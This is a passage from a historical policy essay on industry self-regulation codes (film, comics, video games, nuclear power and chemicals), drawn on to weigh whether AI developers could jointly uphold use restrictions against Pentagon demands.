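Outside pressure persuaded the studios to accept enforcement of the Code. By the end of 1932, nearly 40 religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation. In April 1934 Catholic bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to avoid immoral films. A boycott in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros. owned many cinemas, reportedly cut receipts by 40 percent. Warner was the last major studio holding out against full enforcement. Joseph Breen, a Catholic layman who worked for Hays, had secretly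 helped to plan the campaign.

In June the association put Breen in charge of a new Production Code Administration and abolished the producers' jury. Every approved film would carry a certificate, or seal, and member companies agreed not to release a film without one. They also accepted a $25,000 fine for violations, which Maltby calls "window dressing". The association never tried to collect it, and collecting it would probably have broken antitrust law.

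The seal mattered because the major studios also controlled distribution and the best cinemas. Their first-run theatres brought in about 70 percent of revenue, so a producer who ignored Breen risked losing most of the audience. AI developers have no obvious equivalent, so if they agreed on a ban, a rival that rejected it could still sell directly to the Pentagon.

According to Filmindia's *Hollywood's Production Code* (1940), Breen's office wrote 26,808 opinions between 1934 and 1938, or about 15 a day. Formally, Breen could reject only a finished film, and his comments on scripts were advice. In practice, a studio had little reason to spend money on a film he had said he would reject.

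### What the Code achieved

Congress never created a federal film censor. Maltby credits the association with turning threats to the studios' business structure into arguments about film content, in 1929–30 and again in 1933–34. The Code may not have been decisive, since bills can fail for many reasons. But Hays used stricter enforcement to reassure members of Congress in 1933, and this seems to have worked.

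Under the Code, the studios had to satisfy Breen as well as the existing state censorship boards. The association had tried to have the boards abolished but failed.

Breen's letters also warned studios what censor boards in Britain or the American states were likely to cut. Because studios usually made one version of a film for everyone, audiences in the 41 states without a state board watched films made to suit boards elsewhere. Married couples in Hollywood films, for example, slept in single beds because the British censors required it.

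Breen's office also came to enforce rules that were not in the Code. It discouraged anything that might offend an influential group, and called this "industry policy". Breen defended rejecting scripts that made a US senator the villain or showed police officials as dishonest. In 1939 he had drunken reporters removed from the comedy *His Girl Friday* because newspapermen had complained about earlier films. This shared standard expanded rather than weakened because the office that interpreted it benefited from keeping every powerful group happy.

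### Foreign governments and the Code office

Germany pressured studios through a 1932 decree that let it refuse import permits to any company that ignored warnings and kept distributing, anywhere in the world, films harmful to German prestige. The penalty reached far beyond the product in dispute, as did Hegseth's announced boycott of Anthropic.

Georg Gyssling, who became German consul in Los Angeles in 1933, first used this power against *Captured*, a Warner film about prisoners of war. Jerome Christensen recounts in the Los Angeles Review of Books article *Competition over Collaboration* that Warner agreed to cut scenes but then released the film in America with many of them intact. Gyssling persuaded Berlin to block the film, along with the unrelated musical *42nd Street*. Warner closed its German business in 1934.

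Gyssling targeted the cast of a small independent production, *I Was a Captive of Nazi Germany*. In 1936, while the film was still in production, he sent the decree to its star, Isobel Steele (Motion Picture Herald, 1936). Steele had spent four months in a Berlin prison. JTA's *U.S. Actors Warned by Reich Official on Roles in Anti-Nazi Films* cites the producer as saying that other cast members received similar letters.

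The Code gave Gyssling a better way to press the big studios. It required them to represent the history, institutions and citizens of other nations "fairly", according to History Matters' *Complete Nudity Is Never Permitted*. Gyssling pushed studios to follow the Code office's rules to keep anti-Nazi films off the screen, according to The Daily Beast's *When Hitler's Henchman Called the Shots in Hollywood*. A German demand could then look like ordinary enforcement of a rule the studios had written themselves. But he could threaten a studio's German sales with or without the Code, and he had done so over *Captured* before Breen's office existed.

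The evidence about Italy is clearer. In *Regulating the Screen*, Koppes describes how Breen handled *Idiot's Delight*, an anti-fascist play that MGM wanted to film. Breen demanded many changes to meet the Italian consul's objections. In 1938 he took the script to Rome on his holiday and came back with the government's approval. MGM agreed to most of the changes but refused when the consul also wanted a new title.

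Historians disagree about how far the studios went to please Germany. Ben Urwand argues in *The Collaboration* (2013) that they collaborated with the Nazi government out of greed. *Collaboration between Hitler and Hollywood Documented by Harvard's Urwand* (Harvard Magazine, 2013) reports that his research began with an interview in which the screenwriter Budd Schulberg said that MGM head Louis B. Mayer changed films at the German consul's request. Thomas Doherty, whose *Hollywood and Hitler* appeared the same year, calls Urwand's charges "slanderous and ahistorical". He puts more weight on pressures within the United States, including antisemitism, which made Jewish studio heads wary of films about Nazi persecution.

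Christensen mostly sides with Doherty. He accepts many of Urwand's facts but objects that Urwand treats a few studios as all of Hollywood. By mid-1934, Warner, Universal, Columbia and RKO had left Germany, while MGM, Paramount and Fox stayed.

That split makes the common office more important. Warner had no German business left in 1939, when it made *Confessions of a Nazi Spy*, the first openly anti-Nazi film from a Hollywood studio. Breen still urged Jack Warner to drop it, warning that several countries would ban it. He failed, partly because the script relied on testimony from a real spy trial, which made it hard for him to call the film unfair. An office that serves a whole industry tends to adopt the caution of the members with the most to lose. If AI developers set up a body to interpret a shared ban, a government might influence all of them by threatening only those that depended most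 on its contracts.

Breen's own politics, as well as pressure, influenced his decisions. Koppes quotes antisemitic letters Breen wrote to fellow Catholics and describes his sympathy for Mussolini and Franco. Because one office decided for every studio, his politics affected the whole industry's films.

### The Office of War Information

During the Second World War, the American government wanted influence over scripts too. It could make its own documentaries, but it needed the studios for entertainment films, where Elmer Davis, who ran the Office of War Information, thought propaganda worked best because audiences did not notice it.

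The office began reviewing films in the summer of 1942. It strongly objected to *Little Tokyo, U.S.A.*, which portrayed all Japanese Americans as disloyal, but the film was nearly finished and the studio changed little. The reviewers concluded that they, like Breen, had to see scripts before filming began. In December, Lowell Mellett, the head of the film bureau, told the studios it "would be advisable" to submit them.

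Most studio heads protested loudly, although they had let Breen read their scripts for years. Koppes thinks they were defending their control of production rather than free speech. Davis quickly said that submission was voluntary. In 1943 Congress cut the budget of the office's domestic branch by about 90 percent, partly because of Hollywood's complaints.

The studios' victory did not last. The office's Hollywood staff continued under its overseas branch and persuaded the Office of Censorship, which controlled export licences, to follow their advice on almost every film. Foreign sales often decided whether a film made a profit. Between September 1943 and August 1944, studios changed scripts in 71 percent of the cases where the staff raised an objection or made a suggestion. Some did so gladly, because approved films were distributed in newly liberated markets as the Allied armies advanced.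 Industry-wide objections can defeat one demand, as they did with the GSA's purchasing clause, but the government can still use another power.

The Code office gave the studios little protection from government pressure. Joseph Breen, who ran the office, hated the politics of *Mission to Moscow*, which excused Stalin's purges, but decided he could do little except approve the film because the government supported it.

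Breen was firmer where the Code had a clear rule. Paramount and the Office of War Information worked closely on *The Hitler Gang* (1944), and both wanted to show how brutal the Nazis were. Breen insisted on cuts, and after five months Paramount gave in. The government's reviewers chose not to fight him over sex and blasphemy. This is the closest the Code came to the kind of refusal AI developers would need, because a shared restriction held even though a government agency wanted it relaxed. The restriction was old, applied to every studio and had strong religious support. The agency also cared little about the scenes, much less than the Pentagon cared about Anthropic's terms.

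### How the Code ended

In 1938 the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against the studios, alleging, among other things, that the big companies used the Code to censor the whole industry and keep out controversial subjects. The association responded by narrowing Breen's authority. His staff became more careful about objecting to political films, so the suit at first gave film-makers more freedom.

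After a temporary settlement in 1940, the case against the studios reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1948 that they had violated antitrust law (Digital History, *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc*). The ruling loosened the studios' control of cinemas, which made it easier to show a film without a Production Code seal.

In the same opinion, Justice William Douglas wrote that films were part of the press and that the First Amendment protected them. The ruling did not depend on this, and The Film Daily (1948) reported "a good deal of headscratching" in the industry about what he meant.

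In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court extended free speech protection to films. New York had licensed *The Miracle*, an Italian film, but withdrew the licence after about eight weeks of showings because the state's education board found the film "sacrilegious". The Court abandoned the reasoning of *Mutual Film*, which had denied films protection because they were a business run for profit. Newspapers and books are also sold for profit, the Court noted, and they are protected. It held that a state could not ban a film for sacrilege, but left open whether a state could censor obscene films.

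State censorship shrank gradually. In *Superior Films v. Dept. of Education* (1954), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Douglas argued that the First Amendment makes no distinction between ways of communicating ideas. But Chicago continued to require distributors to submit films before showing them, and the Court upheld that requirement in 1961.

The Code weakened over the same years. Television and foreign films competed for audiences, and directors such as Otto Preminger challenged its limits. In 1968 the industry replaced it with ratings, which classify films by suitable audience instead of restricting what every film may contain.

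### Code or courts?

The courts did more than the Code to protect film-makers from the state. *Burstyn* gave film-makers a right they could use against any censor in the country, whereas the Code only helped them avoid offending censors. The Code mainly benefited the companies, which kept federal regulators away and held on to their cinemas until 1948. Writers and directors bore much of the burden, because the Code limited what they could put on screen.

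But film-makers had to wait 37 years for the Court to change its mind. The Code made those years more predictable, though it may also have prolonged the wait. A small distributor brought the *Burstyn* case, and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a supporting brief. The opinion lists no brief from the studios' association. Companies that had adapted to censorship had less reason to pay for a fight against it, and AI developers that have accepted a tolerable version of "any lawful use" may likewise see less reason to support a case like Anthropic's.

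Even a developer that did sue could not simply rely on *Burstyn*. Film-makers wanted the state to stop blocking their films, and the Court's reasons for protecting films do not clearly extend to a developer that wants to withhold its product from the state through a use restriction.

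## The Comics Code and video game ratings

American comic book publishers adopted a code in 1954, modelled loosely on Hollywood's, and video game companies set up a ratings board 40 years later. Both industries acted after hostile hearings in the US Senate, where senators wanted more restraint. But in 1971 a federal department asked a publisher for a comic that the industry's code office would not approve. The publisher printed it anyway, and the industry changed its rule within months.

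### The seal that outlived its code

Publishers had first tried to regulate themselves in 1948, when critics were already blaming crime comics for juvenile delinquency. Twelve major publishers, who produced about a third of all comics, formed an association with a six-point code and a seal of approval. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) describes how the association failed. Some publishers left because they did not want to be associated with inferior comics, and others because they would not meet the standards. By 1950 the association had stopped reviewing comics, so the seal no longer required anything, but the remaining members kept printing it with the words "Conforms to the Comics Code". Some of the crime and horror comics that senators examined in 1954 carried the seal.

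Dell, the largest publisher, never joined. In *Testimony of Mrs. Helen Meyer*, Dell's vice president told the senators that crime publishers would have used Dell "as an umbrella". Newsdealers had no time to read every comic, so a shared seal would have made crime comics look as wholesome as Dell's. Dell published no crime or horror comics, and its titles, about 15 percent of the industry's total, made up roughly 32 percent of sales. It also answered to Walt Disney and other owners of its characters, who would not let it misuse them.

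An AI developer with firm restrictions has a similar reason to be wary of a shared standard. If Anthropic and Google had endorsed the same red lines in 2026, Anthropic's ban and Google's much weaker wording would have carried the same label.

### The 1954 hearings

By the spring of 1954, publishers were printing more than 30 million crime and horror comics a month, about a fifth of all comics. A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings on them in New York that April and June. Its best-known witness was the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, who said that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry". *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) reports that most other experts disagreed with him about the link between comics and delinquency.

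William Gaines, who ran EC Comics and said he had published the first American horror comics, volunteered to testify. The transcript, *Testimony of William M. Gaines*, records him saying that good taste was his only limit. Senator Estes Kefauver then showed him an EC cover on which a man held an axe and a woman's severed head, and asked whether it was in good taste. Gaines said it was, for a horror comic, but that it would have been in bad taste if the man had held the head higher, so that readers could see blood dripping from the neck. The *New York Times* put his testimony on its front page.

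The senators had little legal power to act on their disgust. In 1948 the Supreme Court had struck down a New York law against publications that massed together stories of bloodshed and lust. The subcommittee rejected censorship, but it warned that "other ways and means" would be found if self-regulation failed. Publishers had a more immediate problem, because sales were falling and many wholesalers were refusing Gaines's comics.

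### Thirteen distributors

Gaines himself called the meeting that led to the new code. He wanted an association that would study whether comics caused delinquency and argue the industry's case. The nine publishers who came voted first to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, which would have ended his best-selling comics, and he walked out. This account comes from *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (2013), a history of the controversy.

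The others founded the Comics Magazine Association of America in September 1954 and adopted the Comics Code on October 26. The final version banned "horror" and "terror" in titles, along with vampires, werewolves and torture, and required good to triumph in every story. It also forbade showing police, judges or government officials in a way that created "disrespect for established authority", a rule that had little to do with horror but that officials had little reason to object to.

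Charles Murphy, a former New York magistrate, ran the code office with five reviewers, who checked pages before publication. By late December they had rejected 126 stories and made publishers replace 5,656 drawings, most often to make women look less curvaceous.

The association could not stop anyone else from publishing, but it could rely on the distributors. Only 13 national companies distributed comics, and the Senate report had said they held a key position. John Goldwater, the association's president and co-publisher of Archie Comics, said that its distributor members would not block unapproved comics, because doing so might be illegal, but in practice most distributors refused comics without the seal.

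This ruined EC's comics business. In September Gaines cancelled his horror and crime titles, at a cost he put at $250,000 a year, but distributors would not carry his cleaner replacements without the seal either. He joined the association at the end of the year because, he said, he would otherwise have had to close his offices. His comics still sold poorly with the seal, and he kept fighting with Murphy. Murphy once objected to a story against racial prejudice because its hero, an astronaut, was black. No rule in the code forbade this, and Murphy backed down when Gaines threatened to tell the press. Gaines soon gave up comics for *Mad*, which he had turned from a comic book into a magazine that the code did not cover.

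Dell also had no seal, but distributors kept carrying its comics, no doubt because they outsold everyone else's. Distributors could do without EC, but they needed Dell's sales. An AI developer whose products are in high demand may likewise be able to stay outside a shared standard, even if the developers who adopted it object.

In AI, the nearest equivalent to the distributors may be the few cloud companies through which many customers reach the leading models. They could make a shared restriction hard to evade by refusing to host any model without it. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026, so they would have to give up business of their own to do so.

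### State laws despite the code

Congress passed no law on comics, but by July 1955 about a dozen states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or restricted their sale to adults. New York held a hearing in February on whether the code was working. Wertham brought a bullwhip and a throwing knife he had ordered through an advertisement in an approved comic. Murphy cancelled the advertisements and, with Goldwater, asked legislators to give the code a fair trial.

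Even after the comics industry adopted its code, New York made it a crime to publish a comic with "crime", "sex", "horror" or "terror" in the title. The law copied part of the code and added a penalty of up to a year in prison. The code did not satisfy the states, though it may have helped keep Congress from regulating comics. Senators already doubted that they could censor them.

### Spider-Man and the drug story

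Around 1970 the federal Department of Health, Education and Welfare asked Stan Lee, Marvel's editor-in-chief, for a story about drug abuse. Lee wrote a three-part Spider-Man story in which the hero's best friend, Harry Osborn, starts taking drugs. The story presented drug use as dangerous and unglamorous, as the department wanted.

The code did not mention drugs, but a catch-all clause prohibited anything that was contrary to its "spirit and intent" and violated good taste. The office had some freedom in applying this clause. In 1967 the office had approved a story whose hero fought opium smugglers. But the code's administrator, Leonard Darvin, was ill when the Spider-Man story came in, and Goldwater was standing in for him. Goldwater refused the seal because the story showed people using drugs, whatever its message. He was still the publisher of Archie, so he was deciding whether a competitor's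 comic could carry the seal.

Marvel took the seal off the cover and published the story in *The Amazing Spider-Man* issues dated May to July 1971. Lee expected the government's request to give him credibility, and his publisher, Martin Goodman, backed him. Readers liked the story, and Marvel then went back to using the seal.

DC, Marvel's main rival, had obeyed the rule. Its head, Carmine Infantino, criticised Marvel for defying the code and said DC would publish no drug stories unless the code changed. The association then revised the code to allow stories about narcotics if they presented addiction "as a vicious habit". By September DC had its own approved story, in which the superhero Green Arrow discovers that his young sidekick is a heroin addict.

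One defection was enough because, once Marvel had published, the ban no longer kept drug stories off the newsstands and only stopped DC from publishing competing ones. The association could have punished Marvel, but that would have meant a public fight with a leading member over an anti-drug story the government had requested.

When Hollywood's code office held firm over *The Hitler Gang*, Paramount had few ways to release a film without a seal, whereas Marvel could publish without the Comics Code seal for three months. The difference suggests that a shared rule's strength depends on the penalty for leaving, even when the government only makes a request.

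The department made no threat, and Lee was happy to write the story, so the episode does not show how a code would hold up under government coercion. As with xAI, though, officials needed only one willing company. The rule was also unusually weak, because it was not written to refuse government requests and publishers had already started relaxing other parts of the code that January. A complete ban on showing drug use also made it harder to warn children about drugs, so the revision arguably improved the code. Developers would find it more embarrassing to drop a ban on mass surveillance that they had publicly defended.

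The Comics Code lasted another 40 years but mattered less and less. DC began publishing some titles without the seal in the 1980s, and Marvel left in 2001 to use its own ratings. By 2010 some publishers were printing the seal on comics they had not submitted for approval, just as members of the first association had done 60 years earlier. DC and Archie, the last two members, quit in January 2011.

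### Video games and the threat of a federal commission

Senators held the first hearing on video game violence on December 9, 1993, after complaints about games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which players fight to the death. Nintendo had insisted on removing the blood from its version. Sega allowed the blood, put an age rating on the box and sold more copies. Nintendo's restriction reduced its sales and did not keep the game away from children.

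In February 1994 Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission to oversee game ratings, while giving the industry time to produce its own system. After a second hearing in March, game companies formed a trade association. In September they set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, and the bill did not advance any further.

The board gives each game an age rating. The most important is M (Mature), for players aged 17 and older. A publisher does not have to cut anything to get a rating, but it may do so to get a lower one. The shared system gave parents more information, while Nintendo, the stricter of the two console makers, became less strict and let the sequel to *Mortal Kombat* keep its blood in 1994.

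### From 85 percent to 13 percent

For several years shops mostly ignored the ratings. After the 1999 school shooting in Littleton, Colorado, President Bill Clinton asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to study how companies marketed violent entertainment. The agency sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops without a parent, and they were able to buy M-rated games 85 percent of the time, according to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2000).

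Game publishers were also undermining the ratings. Unlike the film and music industries, the game industry had a rule against advertising a game to children below its rated age. Yet publishers had marketed 83 of the 118 violent M-rated games in the study to children under 17. One marketing plan listed the target as men aged 17 to 34 "due to M rating", then stated that "the true target is males 12-34". The agency concluded that trade associations had to monitor their members and penalise violations, not just publish a code.

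The FTC kept repeating its shop survey and found that the share of children who could buy an M-rated game fell to 78 percent in 2001, 69 percent in 2003, 42 percent in the winter of 2005–06, 20 percent in 2009 and 13 percent in the winter of 2010–11. The share was again 13 percent in the last survey, in the spring of 2012, the lowest for any of the products the FTC tested.

The improvement is a little smaller than it looks in these numbers, because the last two surveys covered only national and regional chains. In the 2005–06 survey, about a quarter of the shops were local or regional sellers, which sold to 63 percent of the children, compared with 35 percent at national sellers. The surveys also didn't test downloads. But some chains clearly changed their behaviour. Toys "R" Us sold M-rated games to 44 percent of the children in the survey that the FTC (2009) described to Congress, and to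 10 percent in the next one.

Most big retailers had joined a council linked to the ratings board, which sends its own undercover shoppers to members twice a year. The FTC also published results for each chain by name. Legislators added to the pressure. Several states passed laws on game sales in 2005 and 2006, and Senator Hillary Clinton proposed fines for shops that sold M-rated games to minors. Her bill failed and courts blocked the state laws, but sales to children dropped fastest in the years around these efforts.

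Government pressure therefore helped make the ratings work. AI safety standards would not get the same help with use restrictions, because no federal agency would check that developers were still refusing the Pentagon's requests.

### *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*

California's law, passed in 2005, banned selling or renting violent games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on *Burstyn*, the 1952 film case, to give games the same constitutional protection as books and films. To restrict protected speech because of its content, a state must show that its law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

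California argued first that violent games harm children. Scalia replied that the state's studies showed correlation rather than causation, and that the effects were small. Its main expert had admitted finding the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons.

The ratings mattered to California's second argument, that the law helped parents control what their children played. Scalia answered that the industry's system already did much of this, and cited the FTC's 2009 finding that games companies did better than the film and music industries at keeping mature products from children. He wrote that filling the "remaining modest gap" could hardly be a compelling interest. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that 20 percent of under-17s could still buy M-rated games. Scalia responded that no system is perfect, and that about 18 percent of retailers reportedly sold alcohol to minors despite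 the law against it.

The industry could not have made this argument convincingly in 2000, when it had the same ratings but 85 percent of children could get past them. Better enforcement over the next decade gave it that protection, but the ratings probably did not decide the case. Scalia wrote that California's choice to single out games, while leaving cartoons and other violent media alone, was enough on its own to defeat the law.

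AI developers could use a similar argument against a legislature that wanted stricter rules, by showing that their shared standard already worked. But evidence that they all enforced the same ban would hardly help them against the Pentagon.

### Labelling a product and forbidding a use

A game rating describes a game's content and leaves the decision to the buyer. A publisher can sell an M-rated game to any adult, who can then give it to a ten-year-old. The publisher loses few sales by accepting the label, so a rival gains little by refusing it. An AI developer's use restriction limits what the customer can do even after the sale, and a rival can win that customer by dropping the restriction.

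A label can become something like a ban when other companies act on it. Console makers and large retailers have generally refused games rated Adults Only, so publishers cut scenes to avoid that rating. The rating had this effect because companies between the publisher and the player chose to act on it. A warning that a model is unsuitable for autonomous weapons would work the same way only if someone other than the military could keep the military from getting the model.

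Google's "not intended for" clause is close to a label, and the Pentagon accepted it after rejecting Anthropic's bans. Developers could probably agree on a stronger joint warning, for example that none of their models is reliable enough to select targets without human review. They could publish it without losing sales, and it might later help show that the military knew the risk. But the military would still decide whether to heed the warning, and Anthropic had refused to leave that decision to the military.

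## The nuclear operators' institute and the chemical makers' code

Video game ratings began to work once people went into shops to test them. Two safety codes written after disasters show more clearly how much such checking matters. American nuclear operators founded an institute in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it soon had its own inspectors. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and graded their own compliance for more than a decade.

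### How the institute works

Part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted in March 1979. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and in December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs an American nuclear plant has belonged to it since. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, checks whether plants obey the law, while INPO grades them against tougher standards that it writes with its members.

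The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described these inspections in 2011 while considering whether oil companies should copy them. The institute sent a team of about 20 to each of 66 sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then wrote a report.

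The institute graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down. It had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year the institute's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

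Operators also have a financial reason to seek good grades, because their insurer, an industry mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees the institute's assessments and charges less for plants with top grades. An operator that left the institute, which none had tried to do, would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover.

The institute can complain to an operator's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. By 2007 it had never needed to, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). If the institute learns that an operator has failed to report a violation of federal rules, it makes sure the NRC finds out, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The NRC sorts reactors into its own five performance categories, and a reactor in the worst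 one has to shut down. In its 2026 assessments, the NRC put no reactor in the bottom three.

### Peach Bottom

The institute first showed its power at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. More inspections, meetings and letters followed, but the problems continued.

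On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant. That September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the company's executives what a spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from Zech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The institute's president, Zack Pate, called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. A panel of industry experts convened by the institute condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant. Several top executives lost their jobs.

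The oil spill commission says the institute's concerns prompted the shutdown. But the institute had been pressing the company for more than two years by then, and its criticism forced out the executives only after the regulator had closed their plant.

### Why operators policed each other

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over one hundred interviews, the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why rivals put so much effort into each other's plants. After Three Mile Island, each operator's future depended on the conduct of the worst one, because another serious accident could turn the public and the government against nuclear power as a whole. A well-run company therefore had a selfish reason to lend its engineers to a badly run one.

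Conditions in the nuclear industry were unusual. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) summarises Rees as saying that the industry had few companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Nuclear plants improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91 percent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. How much of this the institute caused is hard to tell, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The institute's own Jeff Place gave the operators' staff "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

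The institute's inspections also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. The institute blamed a weak safety culture at the plant, which its inspections are supposed to detect.

The institute and its members keep the grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. Secrecy probably makes staff more candid with inspectors. But in 2011 at least 80 percent of plants had one of the top two grades, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether such results reflect good performance or generous grading.

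The regulator may not always be a reliable backstop either. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of giving way to the industry and counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had not yet made, across at least 62 plants.

### A code that companies graded themselves

Chemical companies also had a problem with their shared reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves. The chemical makers' code, Responsible Care, began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet,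 Bregha and Middelkoop.

In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made the code a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices in areas such as emergency planning and waste. But the code set no targets for results. It called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" with no minimum amount, so a company could arguably comply with a trivial reduction, such as using less office paper.

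Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

### What King and Lenox measured

Andrew King and Michael Lenox, then at New York University, tested the theory that companies will shirk a code that has no penalties against the theory that embarrassment in front of peers, changing values and shared know-how can improve their behaviour anyway.

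They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories above a certain size must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 of these companies as members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They compared the members with all the other chemical companies in the data.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

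Big plants and certain products also pollute more, however well a company runs them. For each branch of the industry and each year, King and Lenox estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size:

expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

Size is the number of employees, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus its expected emissions, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely plants vary. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size, and the company improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

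Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year for companies and 0.021 for individual plants, after allowing for size, starting performance and other characteristics. Both differences were statistically significant.

A stricter test compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, and found no significant difference. But few companies joined or left during those years, so this test could not easily detect an effect. King and Lenox called the finding that members did worse "weakly supported". They were more confident that membership had not helped, since none of these comparisons favoured members.

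The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members reduced theirs faster than before, by about 11 percentage points more each year, while the members' pace barely changed. King and Lenox suggested that the code might have helped most among non-members, by drawing critics' attention to them.

### Why members lagged

Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join the chemical makers' code. A heavy polluter has more to gain from a respectable label, and after an accident it can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Economists call this adverse selection. Dell stayed out of the comics association because it feared that worse publishers would join to gain respectability.

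Which companies joined the code does not fully explain its members' slow improvement. Dirty companies generally improved faster than clean ones, probably because they had not yet made the easy changes, so a code that attracted them should have shown faster progress. This suggests that the slow improvement was partly due to what members did after joining. With no inspector and no real risk of expulsion, a company could benefit from the code's reputation without paying for new equipment, a problem known as moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) adds free riding, in which companies benefit from others' efforts to improve the industry's reputation.

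Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. If so, they may also have had less room to improve. Emissions are also only part of what the code covers.

The oil spill commission judged the programme more favourably. It cited research suggesting that peer pressure mattered more than formal sanctions, because executives of leading companies used industry meetings to press laggards to improve. Nuclear chief executives did the same, but they had inspectors' grades to rely on, while chemical executives had only what each company reported about itself.

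### Later studies and outside auditors

Economists who later studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 reached a harsher conclusion. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year at the time. Because companies choose whether to join, simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading, so the economists relied partly on whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

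The record on accidents looks better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the cost of accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year and found that the programme improved safety. The two results are compatible because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

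The association began to change the programme in the early 2000s. Its defenders told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. Independent certification of members' management systems followed. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report and says his research with Lenox helped bring about the reform. He thinks effective programmes need impartial checks and pressure from outside the industry.

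It is less clear how well certification worked, because the main pollution studies stop in 2001. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company has procedures for reducing waste, and adopting procedures is easier than reducing waste.

### When the state wants less

Both codes covered things the government also wanted companies to do. The institute that some policy writers have proposed for frontier AI could therefore enforce safety tests well but have no regulator's support when a member gave up a use restriction.

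AI developers are also not hostages of each other in Rees's sense. An accident at one nuclear plant would have hurt every operator, but when OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, some of its customers switched to Claude. A developer that gives in may damage trust in the whole industry, but it can also send business to rivals that hold out, so they have less reason to stop it from giving in.

Insurance would be a weak substitute for a regulator. Developers could set up a mutual insurer that refused to cover any member that dropped a shared ban, but a government that wanted a member's model could promise to pay for any damage itself. Federal law already limits what nuclear operators owe the public after an accident.

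Outside inspection could still help, since an auditor who read every member's contracts could stop a company from claiming to meet a standard it had quietly abandoned. King and Lenox could catch the chemical companies because federal law made factories publish their emissions. No law makes developers publish their military contracts, and the government blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's. An auditor would need the Pentagon's permission to read it.

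## The Global Network Initiative: a code for refusing government demands

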